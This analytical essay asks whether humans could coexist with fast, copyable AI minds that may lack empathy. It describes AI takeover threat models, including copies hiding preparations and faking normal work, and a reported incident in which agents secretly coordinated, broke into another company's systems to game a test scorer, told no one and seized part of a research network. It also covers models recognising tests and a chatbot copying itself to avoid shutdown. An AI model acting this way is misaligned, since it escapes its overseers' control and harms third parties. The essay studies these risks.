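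Even with fast review, some work may get through slowly. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied an automated reviewer from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. At any given moment, human-written pull requests that it had reviewed were about 4 percent more likely to merge than pull requests it had not reviewed, while reviewed ones from bots were 21.5 percent less likely. This might mean the reviewer helped people spot poor work by bots, but the study measured merging, not how many faults the reviewer caught.

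An AI monitor also has to be trustworthy. If it shares the weaknesses of the system it watches, both may miss the same fault. If it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, it may not report the faults it finds. People can test a monitor by planting faults and counting how many it reports. They can do this in advance and at their own pace, which is an advantage over trying to follow the fast system directly.

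The monitor's powers matter as much as its speed. Suppose it can only raise an alarm, and a person takes ten minutes to respond. A system running at 50 times human speed can do 500 minutes of human work in that time, which is more than an eight-hour working day. A monitor that can pause the system by itself removes most of that delay, and a person can then take an afternoon to decide whether to restart the system. But each pause takes away some of the speed the owner paid for, so the owner has a reason to make pauses rare.

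## What changes when a mind can be copied

A single mind would be outnumbered even if it were very fast, but an AI developer can make more. A trained model is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the system responds to input. To start another instance, someone copies the file to another computer and runs it. The new instance can immediately do everything the model learned in training, and it has the same flaws in its behavior.

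People cannot copy their abilities into someone else. A surgeon may teach an apprentice for ten years and pass on only part of her skill. Identical twins share their genes, but each has to learn French separately. The Manhattan Project had one John von Neumann, and he could not attend two meetings at once.

Human vices cannot be copied either. A ruthless man who wants a thousand equally ruthless followers has to find them, pay them and tell them his plan. Some will refuse, some will reveal the plan, and one may try to replace him as leader. Hobbes thought the weak could always kill the strong by joining forces. An AI that could start its own copies would have allies from the beginning, provided the copies were willing to act together. It also would not age, since its file lasts as long as somebody stores it.

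In people, dangerous skills also tend to come with reasons for restraint. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, points out in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that somebody able to release a plague is probably highly educated, with a promising career and a lot to lose. He worries that AI will give the same skill to people with nothing to lose. His concern is people misusing AI, but the point about restraint also applies to the AI itself, because a copy has a virologist's knowledge without having a career at stake.

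Instances share only what the model learned in training. Each works from its own context, meaning the instructions, documents and messages it has received. If one instance discovers something, the others don't have that information until someone gives it to them or the developer trains the model further.

Kaj Sotala, in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012), lists four advantages that digital minds would have in working together: copyability, perfect cooperation, improved communication and the transfer of skills. If people owe most of their power to shared knowledge, as Grace argues, the last two may matter more than the number of minds. Digital minds can be copied because they are software, but perfect cooperation is a prediction about their behaviour that needs separate evidence.

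### How many copies one training run pays for

Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a developer who has just finished training a model has enough computers to run a great many copies at once.

Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. Running the model takes about 2N operations per token, because the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds up the results. Training takes about 6N per token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations again. The whole training run therefore takes about 6ND operations. If it lasts T seconds, the same computers can afterwards process

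(6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T

tokens a second. The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model costs more to train and more to run in the same proportion.

Suppose D is 15 trillion and training takes 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The computers can then process about 5.2 million tokens a second. If each instance needs 10 tokens a second, or about 450 words a minute, the computers can run about 520,000 instances. Working day and night, these instances could put in as many hours as about 2.2 million people working 40-hour weeks. The developer could also run fewer, faster instances, such as 52,000 at 100 tokens a second.

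Several things lower the figure:

- Reading takes computing too. In Sumner's project, each instance wrote about 11 tokens a second on average but took in nearly 100. At that rate, the same computers could run only about 48,000 instances.
- Computers usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model, because they produce each instance's tokens one after another and spend much of the time fetching parameters from memory.
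- A model may write out pages of reasoning for a decision that a person would make silently, so 10 tokens a second is not 10 tokens of finished work.
- The developer also needs the computers to serve customers and train the next model.

A developer can run more copies of a model by buying more computers or by making a smaller version that needs less computation. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions, also raises the number of copies. It adds to the computation used in training without increasing the computation needed for each token afterwards, so the developer finishes training with more computers for each copy it might run.

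The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but developers already run agents in large numbers. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in one set of experiments in July 2026, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

### From a workforce to a rival population

Holden Karnofsky made a much larger estimate in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed that the first AI able to do roughly any intellectual work a human can would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. The computing used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could instead use that computing to run several hundred million copies for a year each, a number equal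 to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

By the rule of thumb, the compute used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens would be enough for only about 140,000 years of work at 10 tokens a second. Karnofsky's number is some 2,000 times larger because he assumed far more training compute relative to the compute needed to run the model. At 10 tokens a second, his figures imply training on about 33 quadrillion tokens. He took them from a forecast for around 2036, so they do not describe current systems.

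Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being cleverer than humans. He supposes that, for some reason, the systems all want to overthrow people and coordinate to do it. Copies with ordinary human skills could earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, until there were about as many of them as humans. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

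Karnofsky thinks the copies could prepare for people trying to switch off their computers. They could recruit human allies to rent computers under the allies' names, or fake records of normal work. They would mostly behave well until many could act at once, much as people may avoid hopeless riots before a revolution. He does not think keeping copies scarce would solve the problem, because a single AI that broke into enough computers could make a few copies of itself, earn money and rent more computers.

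All this concerns what the copies could do if they were hostile and united, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument. A starting population of half a million is the size of a very large company's staff, and only 0.01 percent of the world's working-age population. To rival humanity, the copies would first have to grow in number, which depends on chip factories, power stations and customers, and their owner would have a good chance of noticing. But Cortés began his conquest of Mexico with 500 men, and half a million skilled conspirators could do a great deal of damage without rivalling humanity.

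Amodei describes a similar picture, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects that the computers used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He imagines 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should say about them. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

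Unlike Karnofsky, he discusses how likely it is to make that choice. He rejects the claim that training inevitably produces a desire for power, which he says mistakes a vague conceptual argument for proof. In his experience, models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. His more modest worry is that AI systems are hard to predict and that some of their odd behaviour will be persistent and destructive. People vary enormously, but AI systems share much of their training, so a flaw in that training may affect many systems at once.

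### A plot whose members think alike

Suppose that everyone who hears about a plot has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. If k people decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^k. Identical copies in exactly the same situation would all make the same choice, so the chance that none of them reports it is 95 percent however many there are.

| Number in the plot | All silent, if they decide independently | All silent, if they decide identically |
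|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% |
| 50 | 8% | 95% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 95% |

This is a serious loss, because large crimes among humans usually need many people, and the difficulty of keeping them all quiet protects everybody else. More encouragingly, copying also makes it less likely that anyone betrays an employer at all. Suppose that each of 200 employees has a 1 percent chance of being a thief. If they are independent people, the chance that at least one is a thief is 87 percent. If they are perfect copies, the chance is only 1 percent, but in that case all 200 are thieves, which would almost never happen with independent people.

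Real instances fall somewhere in between, because their contexts differ and the software that runs them usually chooses words partly at random. If 50 instances were equally likely to all decide together or all decide independently, they would all stay silent about 51 percent of the time.

Copies that think alike can also want different outcomes. Two copies of a selfish man will fight over the last seat in a lifeboat. A chess program that plays against itself tries to beat its own copy. Sumner's reviewing instances rejected code that other instances had written. Copies whose developer taught them to care only about their own assignments might therefore be rather bad at conspiring with each other.

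Whether copies could trust each other is also an open question. A copy can predict what another will do by considering what it would do itself, and human plotters can't predict each other nearly as well this way. But the copy has to know that the other is also a copy and has not received different instructions.

### Twelve hundred agents in July 2026

The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence so far about how copies behave when they find one another. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and it meant many of them to work in isolation. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, later investigated at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another (Wijk et al.). The agents exchanged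 more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved were instances of one internal research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

The agents were trying to pass their test. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the ExploitGym programs cannot be exploited in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

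*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to produce the right answers within four hours. But they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

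Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI's scorer did not have. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and assumed that OpenAI's version worked the same way. One might fear this kind of shared mistake from a workforce that thinks alike. But the agents did correct one another on other matters. When some proposed that memory problems were causing their virtual computers to restart, others reported counterexamples and the idea lost support.

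The agents were impressively organised. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. It had taken over research from an earlier agent with the same task and a smaller budget. The agents invented mailboxes, and rules for pausing or vetoing one another's actions. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Several agreed, some after noting that they had little chance of passing anyway. Copies that cared only about their own tasks would have had little reason to help strangers in this way.

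This was still far from Sotala's perfect cooperation. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to stop. One announced a risky step and waited only about 40 seconds for objections. Trust between copies was evidently not automatic, but they built a system for it within five days. After an agent accidentally posted a message under another's name, some began to use digital signatures to prove who they were.

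Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes a few that called the activity unethical and left. When another asked whether it could email a real person to request access to data, a fellow agent vetoed the idea as manipulation. But more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board as the attack took off quickly joined, and Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent took as permission.

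No agent told a human about the attack. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. If 700 people had each independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting the attack, the chance that nobody did would have been less than one in a thousand. This looks very much like a shared disposition, though the agents were also in the same situation. Some could see no easy way to reach a person, and others thought reporting was not part of their task.

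LeCun's comment that the agents did exactly what people had asked does not fit this evidence well. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly told each agent to use only one specified weakness, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. His criticism of the sandboxes is better supported, since better ones would have kept the agents apart.

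It is harder to say whether they cooperated because they were copies. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol also joined in, so the agents did not need identical parameters to cooperate. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as an extension of that training. Copies of a model with different training might have ignored one another. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never used the message board.

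The investigation also had limits. The researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, which defined the scope and could remove confidential details from their report, though they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. There was too much material for the researchers to read themselves, so they relied on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. These instances often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, which would be dangerous in an AI monitor.

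The agents' motive matters as much to the coexistence argument as their coordination. Nothing in the two reports suggests that they wanted to rule anybody, which gives some support to the motive version. But they still broke into another company's computers because doing so seemed useful for passing a test, so the absence of a wish to dominate did not make them safe.

They also still depended on the computers they were running on. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators think an outside process probably ended their runs. Activity fell sharply but did not end. According to OpenAI, agents went on to attack the company's own research network and gained full control of part of it on 19 July, when a security alert finally led staff to investigate.

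### Testing one model thousands of times

Copying also gives developers a way to check an AI's character that employers don't have with people. Before releasing a model, a developer can run almost the equivalent of leaving a job applicant alone with the cash box 10,000 times and wiping his memory after each attempt. An employer has to rely on checks such as interviewing the applicant for a few days and calling his former boss.

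If n independent trials produce no failures, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. No employer has comparable evidence about a human applicant. But copying also multiplies the opportunities for failure. If 500,000 instances each carry out ten tasks a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 1,500 failures a day. To be confident of fewer than one a day on average, the developer would need about 15 million trials without a failure. The same 500,000 instances could complete that many in three days, so the testing would be expensive but not unreasonable.

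The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests. In another experiment, when researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. A person on probation may also behave better than usual, but he has to keep it up for months and may slip. A model that could reliably recognise tests might pass all 15 million and still behave worse in real use.

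Researchers can partly get around this by looking inside the model, as they did in that experiment. They can identify patterns in its calculations that correspond to particular ideas, strengthen or weaken those patterns, and see what changes. If this ruins one copy, they still have the original. Amodei compares looking inside a model to opening a watch that still keeps time to find out whether it is about to break.

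Developers can also repeat a situation with one thing changed, whereas a court cannot rerun a burglary to find out what would have prevented it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would attack the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This is the company's own result, and a hundredth of a high rate may still be too high.

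Once a developer finds a fault in a model, it can correct every copy it runs, whereas a school that found a similar fault in its pupils would have to win them over one at a time. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat during training, but gave it tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude instead that cheating was welcome because it would reveal flaws in the tasks.

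A mistaken correction would spread just as widely, so developers have good reason to try changes on a few instances first. In an emergency, they can withdraw a model. OpenAI quarantined the parameters of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which put every copy it controlled out of use, so Wijk and colleagues could not question the model themselves.

The developer can correct or withdraw only the copies it controls. If someone has stolen the model file, or the developer has published it for anyone to download, the old version can keep running with the same faults.

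## What changes when a mind may lack empathy

Hume's imaginary creatures were too weak to resist or punish people, so only human kindness could protect them. People would be in the same position if AIs became too fast to supervise and too numerous to fight, and their safety would depend on what the AIs wanted. This does not alarm supporters of the motive version of the coexistence argument, because they see no reason why a machine would want to rule anybody.

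### Domination as a primate habit

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), blames the fear of an AI takeover on a confusion between intelligence and motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and this ability doesn't supply the goal. Humans want to dominate rivals and amass resources because the competition of natural selection shaped their brains. In his view, anyone who expects the same of a computer is mistaking a trait of the human brain for part of intelligence itself.

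LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador used other animals to make a similar case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. The two sexes are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference. Zador and LeCun think the urge to dominate is linked more closely to testosterone than to intelligence.

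In a 2024 interview with TIME, LeCun also argued that the smartest people do not want to dominate others, and said that he had no desire to be anyone's boss. He added that developers would not give AI a desire to dominate, because building such a system would be stupid and nobody would buy it.

His claim about the smartest people is an impression. The Swedish military records show that members of parliament and chief executives scored above average, but not whether clever men wanted power more or were better at getting it. The interviewer objected instead that people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. Similarly, if only one AI system in a thousand sought control, it might still end up with more money and computers than the other 999.

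AI may not escape natural selection, either. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on this question, notes that by the optimists' reasoning, people might have to fear intelligent aliens, because they would have evolved, but not machines that people built. Yet developers keep the models that perform well and discard the others, which is also a form of selection. Such selection need not produce selfishness. Breeders have selected dogs for thousands of years and mostly made them friendlier. The outcome depends on what the selectors reward and whether they can tell which traits they are getting.

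### Power as a means

An agent can seek power without enjoying it. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different goals give an agent reason to seek power, resources and its own survival. Someone who wants to end malaria and someone who wants to own every stamp would both find money useful, and both would need to stay alive to pursue their goals. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Hinton says that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive.

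LeCun's remark that people will set the goals therefore doesn't settle the question, because a system can work out a goal that nobody built in. Grace has a better answer. She accepts that power would be useful for most goals, but thinks seizing it would not be worthwhile for most of them.

A small calculation shows when she would be right. Measure how fully an agent achieves its goal on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that it achieves V if it leaves power alone, 1 if it seizes power successfully, and 0 if it tries and fails, because people switch it off. If its chance of success is p, trying is worth p on average. An agent that cares only about its goal should therefore try whenever

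p > V.

Now suppose the agent also dislikes harming people, and let h be the weight of that reluctance on the same scale. It should try only if p − h > V. Since p cannot exceed 1, the agent should not try if h is at least 1 − V, whatever its chance of success.

| Achieved without seizing power (V) | Chance of success needed if h = 0 | Reluctance that rules it out at any odds (h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 0.01 |
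| 0.60 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.999 |

An agent that keeps a warehouse in order might belong in the top row. It already gets nearly everything it wants, so a small risk of failure is enough to deter it. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible belongs in the bottom row, because almost all the world's metal has yet to be made into paperclips. Grace's answer works well for modest goals as long as success is uncertain.

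However, speed and copying make success more likely, and as its probability p approaches 1, even the warehouse agent has something to gain. Only its reluctance to harm people would then stop it, though a little reluctance would be enough. An agent with a boundless goal would need an enormous amount.

Some philosophers object to any talk of an AI's goals. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, Boudry (2026) denies that real systems have the survival drive of the computer in the film *2001*. In another essay, *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that nearly all takeover stories assume an autonomous agent with a unified set of goals. He thinks a language model that appears to deceive has no self whose future the deception could serve. He may be right, but a chess program also has no self and still plays to win. Companies are also building agents that pursue long tasks, so the assumption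 he criticises is becoming easier to defend.

### The decency that evolution supplied

Natural selection gave people empathy, shame and pride as well as ambition. If a machine lacks ambition because it did not evolve, it may lack the others too. Anyone who makes the motive version of the argument and also cites humans' good behaviour as evidence must therefore assume that AI lacks one inherited human trait but shares several others.

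People's good motives are real, and they do not depend entirely on what others might do. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future brain-like AI, gives an example in the discussion under his 2026 post on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. An old woman is alone with her dying daughter in a house cut off by a blizzard, and nobody will ever learn what she does. Byrnes predicts that more than 90 percent of women in her place would comfort the daughter instead of, say, washing the dishes. A critic agreed that empathy exists but replied that maternal instinct is unusually strong and that plenty of people neglect their dying parents, which is a fair point about how far empathy reaches.

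In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes four drives that he thinks explain much of human social life:

- Sympathy makes people feel good when their friends are happy and bad when they suffer.
- The desire for approval makes them want their friends and idols to think well of them. Byrnes believes that pride and respect for social norms grow out of it.
- Schadenfreude makes them enjoy an enemy's suffering.
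- A drive to provoke makes them want to pick fights with enemies.

He would leave the last two out of an AI, and to that extent he agrees with LeCun that engineers could choose the better parts of human nature. But he says his account of how the brain produces these drives is only a sketch, and someone would have to turn it into working code.

Sympathy alone could also go wrong. An AI that cared only about people's pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes also wants AI to have the desire for approval, because it leads people to respect what others actually want. Human sympathy seems to respond to cues such as faces and voices, and it rarely extends to bacteria. An AI's sympathy might respond to the wrong cues, so that it felt nothing for people or spent a fortune on the welfare of teddy bears.

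Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues that AI cannot be ethical because ethics rests on feelings such as pain and love, which require a biological nervous system. An AI could act lovingly because that served its aims, but it could stop if it calculated that something else would serve them better. The argument depends heavily on Stewart's assertion that nobody could ever manufacture or simulate such a nervous system. His comparison with psychopaths also raises some difficulty. Psychopaths have nervous systems and feel pain, so a body is clearly not enough to make someone care about others.

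### People with little empathy

Psychopathy is the closest thing to a natural experiment on intelligence without empathy. Psychologists usually measure it with Robert Hare's checklist of 20 items, such as superficial charm, lack of remorse and impulsiveness. An interviewer scores each item from 0 to 2, and in North America a total of 30 or more usually counts as psychopathy.

By that measure roughly 1 percent of adults are psychopaths, while commonly cited estimates for North American prisoners range from 15 to 25 percent. Looser definitions give higher numbers. A commenter on Byrnes's post says that 10 percent of the population are sociopaths, but gives no source. If the true shares are 1 percent of adults and 20 percent of prisoners, a psychopath is about 25 times as likely as anyone else to be in prison. That ratio exaggerates the effect of lacking empathy, because a criminal past raises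 a person's score on the checklist.

By the same numbers, about four in five prisoners are not psychopaths. People with ordinary empathy commit a good deal of violence, often against enemies or people they have learned to despise. So giving a machine a typical human conscience would not guarantee that it is safe.

A psychopath can understand other people without caring about them. A skilful swindler, for example, uses his understanding of his victim to rob her. An AI might likewise know exactly what its users meant and have no reason to care. Pinker calls it self-refuting to imagine an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains but stupid enough to cause havoc by misunderstanding its instructions, because interpreting what people mean is part of intelligence. This is a good answer to stories about literal-minded machines, but it does not show that an AI that understood its instructions would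 care about following them.

Societies have survived their psychopaths mostly because the other conditions on the checklist for peace still held. Psychopaths think at the same speed as everyone else and are greatly outnumbered, and most of the police officers, jurors and relatives around them have normal empathy. Many are also impulsive, which gets them caught. This offers some reassurance that a society can cope with minds that lack empathy when the other conditions hold, but no society has faced a million identical psychopaths.

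An AI without empathy might still be more patient than a typical psychopath. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patience leads selfish players to cooperate as long as their victims can retaliate. A patient, selfish AI would therefore be safer to live with than an impulsive criminal while people could still punish it, but its patience would not protect them after they lost that ability.

### Imitating people, or searching for what works

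Byrnes wrote his post as a dialogue with a fictional optimist, who makes something very like the coexistence argument. Nearly all the minds anyone has met, human or artificial, are not ruthless sociopaths, so why expect the next one to be? By a ruthless sociopath he means something that will lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its ends, and is indifferent to whether anybody lives or dies. His answer goes roughly like this:

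1. An AI that founds companies or invents new sciences is doing something that random actions would practically never achieve. There has to be an explanation of how it finds actions that work.
2. In practice there are two. The AI may have learned to do what skilled people do, or it may search for whatever actions lead to the outcome it wants.
3. Imitation learning, which trains a system to do what humans do in the same situation, carries over human restraint, because the people it copies are mostly not ruthless.
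4. A search carries over nothing of the kind. Its purpose is to find the actions that score best, by any means available.
5. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence will have to rely on search.
6. Unless somebody invents a way to prevent it, a superintelligence will therefore be ruthless.

A good deal of experience supports the fourth step. In one well-known experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down instead. Byrnes thinks a powerful search would find similar loopholes in moral instructions. A rule that lying is bad would become a rule that getting caught lying is bad, and the aim of making people happy might lead to drugging them by force.

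Humans use search too, which complicates the argument. If a mathematician tries a method of proof and it fails, he is less likely to use it on the next problem of that kind. Byrnes regards this as reinforcement learning inside the brain. In *Foom & Doom 2* he attributes all competent human behaviour to such learning, and the competence of today's language models largely to imitation. Yet people are not ruthless, which he explains by the social instincts evolution gave them. Humans therefore show that a mind can combine powerful search with decency, but not that a mind with powerful search will be decent by default.

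Humans are therefore useful evidence of another kind, because children learn through a process that often produces adults who care about strangers, and occasionally about animals that cannot repay them. Engineers would not need to repeat evolution to copy that process. But they would need to find out how it works, and observing that most people are nice is little help with that. Byrnes works on this approach, and adds that becoming kind may require a human body and a human childhood.

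The fifth step is much less secure. To defend it, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position went from the Stone Age to a $100 trillion economy without outside help. He thinks the models would make no progress, because their mistakes would accumulate unless something selected the ideas that worked. If engineers added such a selection process, the models would learn more and more from it, and the restraint they had learned from human text would fade.

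### Whether human motives would last

Levoso, a commenter, expects developers to produce something ruthless by accident unless they are careful or very lucky, but suggested a stronger argument that optimists could make. In that argument, developers could start with a model that imitates people and then train it by reinforcement learning, which might produce a capable planner that still has humanlike goals. Humans invented writing and mathematics, so a really good imitation of humans should be able to do such things too, presumably with human scruples.

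Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the way the person changes during that month. Written notes would not be enough to replace that change. He imagines a series of clever people who have never heard of linear algebra, each given one hour and everyone else's notes. None would have time to understand the earlier ideas well enough to add to them. A model that kept inventing new fields would need to keep changing its own parameters, and he thinks the training for those changes would have to reward results.

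Another commenter thought that developers could keep training the model's character as it learned, and put the chance of getting "nice AIs" above 50 percent. People also interpret new experiences through the values they already have, and an AI might do the same.

To illustrate this disagreement, suppose that each round of learning adds material equal to a tenth of everything so far. After 50 rounds, the original human material makes up 1/1.1^50 of the total, or about 0.9 percent. If developers devote 5 percent of every round to training good character, that training and the original material together make up about 5.8 percent after 50 rounds, and never fall below 5 percent. Nobody knows whether 5 percent would be enough. A small amount of training can have a large effect on behaviour, but rewarding the model for results might teach it to fake good character.

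People are good at reading one another, so as humans evolved, anyone who only pretended to care about his friends would probably have ended up with fewer of them. A commenter objected that this pressure made most humans sincere, and that developers could apply more of it to AI, since they can look inside a model and repeat an experiment with one detail changed. Byrnes doubts this, because pretending is easy for somebody who feels no strain in lying, and training a model whenever its thoughts look suspicious may teach it to hide them. He also argues that a clever schemer could copy whatever kind behaviour was useful and drop it when it stopped being useful.

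Evolution produced love, though it could in principle have produced people who coldly schemed for as many grandchildren as possible. Byrnes argues that evolution could not install such an abstract goal, and that humans are not clever enough to pursue it well over a lifetime. This is plausible, but it makes humans hard for either side of the debate to use as evidence, because neither limit necessarily applies to a superintelligence.

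Byrnes described some results that would count against his view. He would definitely be confused if a company trained a model only by rewarding correct results, without any imitation, and the model wasn't psychopathic. He would probably be confused if a model remained decent after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning no longer resembled any language. He might also be confused if reinforcement learning produced results that the original imitator could practically never have reached.

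### How language models behave

Byrnes, who is concerned with what current language models do, thinks they pose a negligible risk of extinction and seem basically safe overall. Stewart is concerned with whether such a model feels anything, and quotes a remark that it is "inherently sociopathic" compared with a typical human.

Quanta Magazine describes a dramatic test that Hinton has used in his warnings. Researchers instructed a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. An email then informed it that the company was abandoning this goal and shutting it down, and explained how it might copy itself to the new server. Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." But the researchers had given the chatbot a single overriding goal and told it to disregard everything else, which means a low V and an h of zero in the earlier calculation. The test shows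 that a model can treat survival as a means to a goal when people supply nearly all the reasoning, but it is weak evidence that the model cares about survival otherwise.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face are more troubling, because they were instructed to stay within their task. They broke in mainly to learn how a scorer worked, much as Byrnes would expect from a system that searches for whatever works. But a few agents refused on ethical grounds, as one would hope if they were imitating people.

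Imitation can also carry over human vices. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported what they called emergent misalignment. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, some of which favoured AI control over humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared in a control experiment where the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

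The control matters because the code was equally insecure in both cases. The model seems to have learned something about the sort of character who would secretly give a customer faulty work, and then behaved like that character elsewhere. It was only answering questions, not trying to seize power, and Betley and colleagues chose the questions partly because they brought out the effect. Even so, the result is a problem for LeCun's claim that AI will have no wish to dominate unless somebody builds it in, because nobody had trained this model to favour AI rule.

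The same mechanism could work in people's favour. According to *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, ideas such as "helpful" and "harmless" correspond to characters that a language model already knows from human writing, and developers can select these characters fairly easily. On an optimistic reading, a few dozen examples of good behaviour might be enough to point a model towards what humans mean by "good". The essay accepts that choosing a character has worked so far, but concludes that characters only partly explain how AI behaves and that relying on them is a risky plan for a superintelligence.

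### A kind person, copied a million times

Suppose engineers could build an AI with full human empathy by exactly emulating the mind of a nurse whose neighbours all trust her with their house keys, and could then run it at 50 times human speed and make a million copies. Byrnes similarly suggests that anyone who could build one AI with John von Neumann's abilities could probably build a million, all thinking faster than he did and sharing what they learned. Byrnes would call the result a superintelligence.

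The nurse would begin with the right motives, but her life would be very strange. She would live through 50 years in one calendar year, so a patient's ten-minute description of his symptoms would last more than eight hours for her. Almost all her company would be copies of herself, who share her blind spots and would quickly forgive them. She would have little of the ordinary contact through which people learn that they are becoming unbearable.

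If her values had a 1 percent chance of going badly wrong in each of those 50 years, each copy would have a 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 percent, chance of having gone wrong by the end. If the million copies changed independently, about 605,000 decent nurses would remain to restrain the others. If they all changed together, either all of them would still be decent or none would.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* points out that a language model growing into a superintelligence would have no example of a kind superintelligence to follow. One reader replied that people who made themselves much cleverer would not have one either. The nurse is in that position. Her experience on the ward would be some guide, but there somebody could always stop her.

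Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether decency can survive such an imbalance of power, and *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* presents both sides as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist partly accepts the theory that people generally act to gain prestige, but argues that a superintelligence with that motive might brainwash people into adoring it. The pessimist also notes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would ever discover, so imagining getting caught would not deter it.

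The optimist says this misdescribes honesty. Byrnes dislikes lying even to people who would not mind, and he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing when he is sure he is right. He cares about being an honest person. People can also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, and they cannot brainwash a cartoon character into admiring them.

The pessimist answers that pride needs occasional contact with real people who might disapprove, and that people who go without it, or who hold unchecked power, tend to lose their restraint and good sense. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. One leader is weak evidence, and Lee still had to deal with colleagues, voters and foreign governments. The pessimist can cite many examples from the twentieth century's mass killings.

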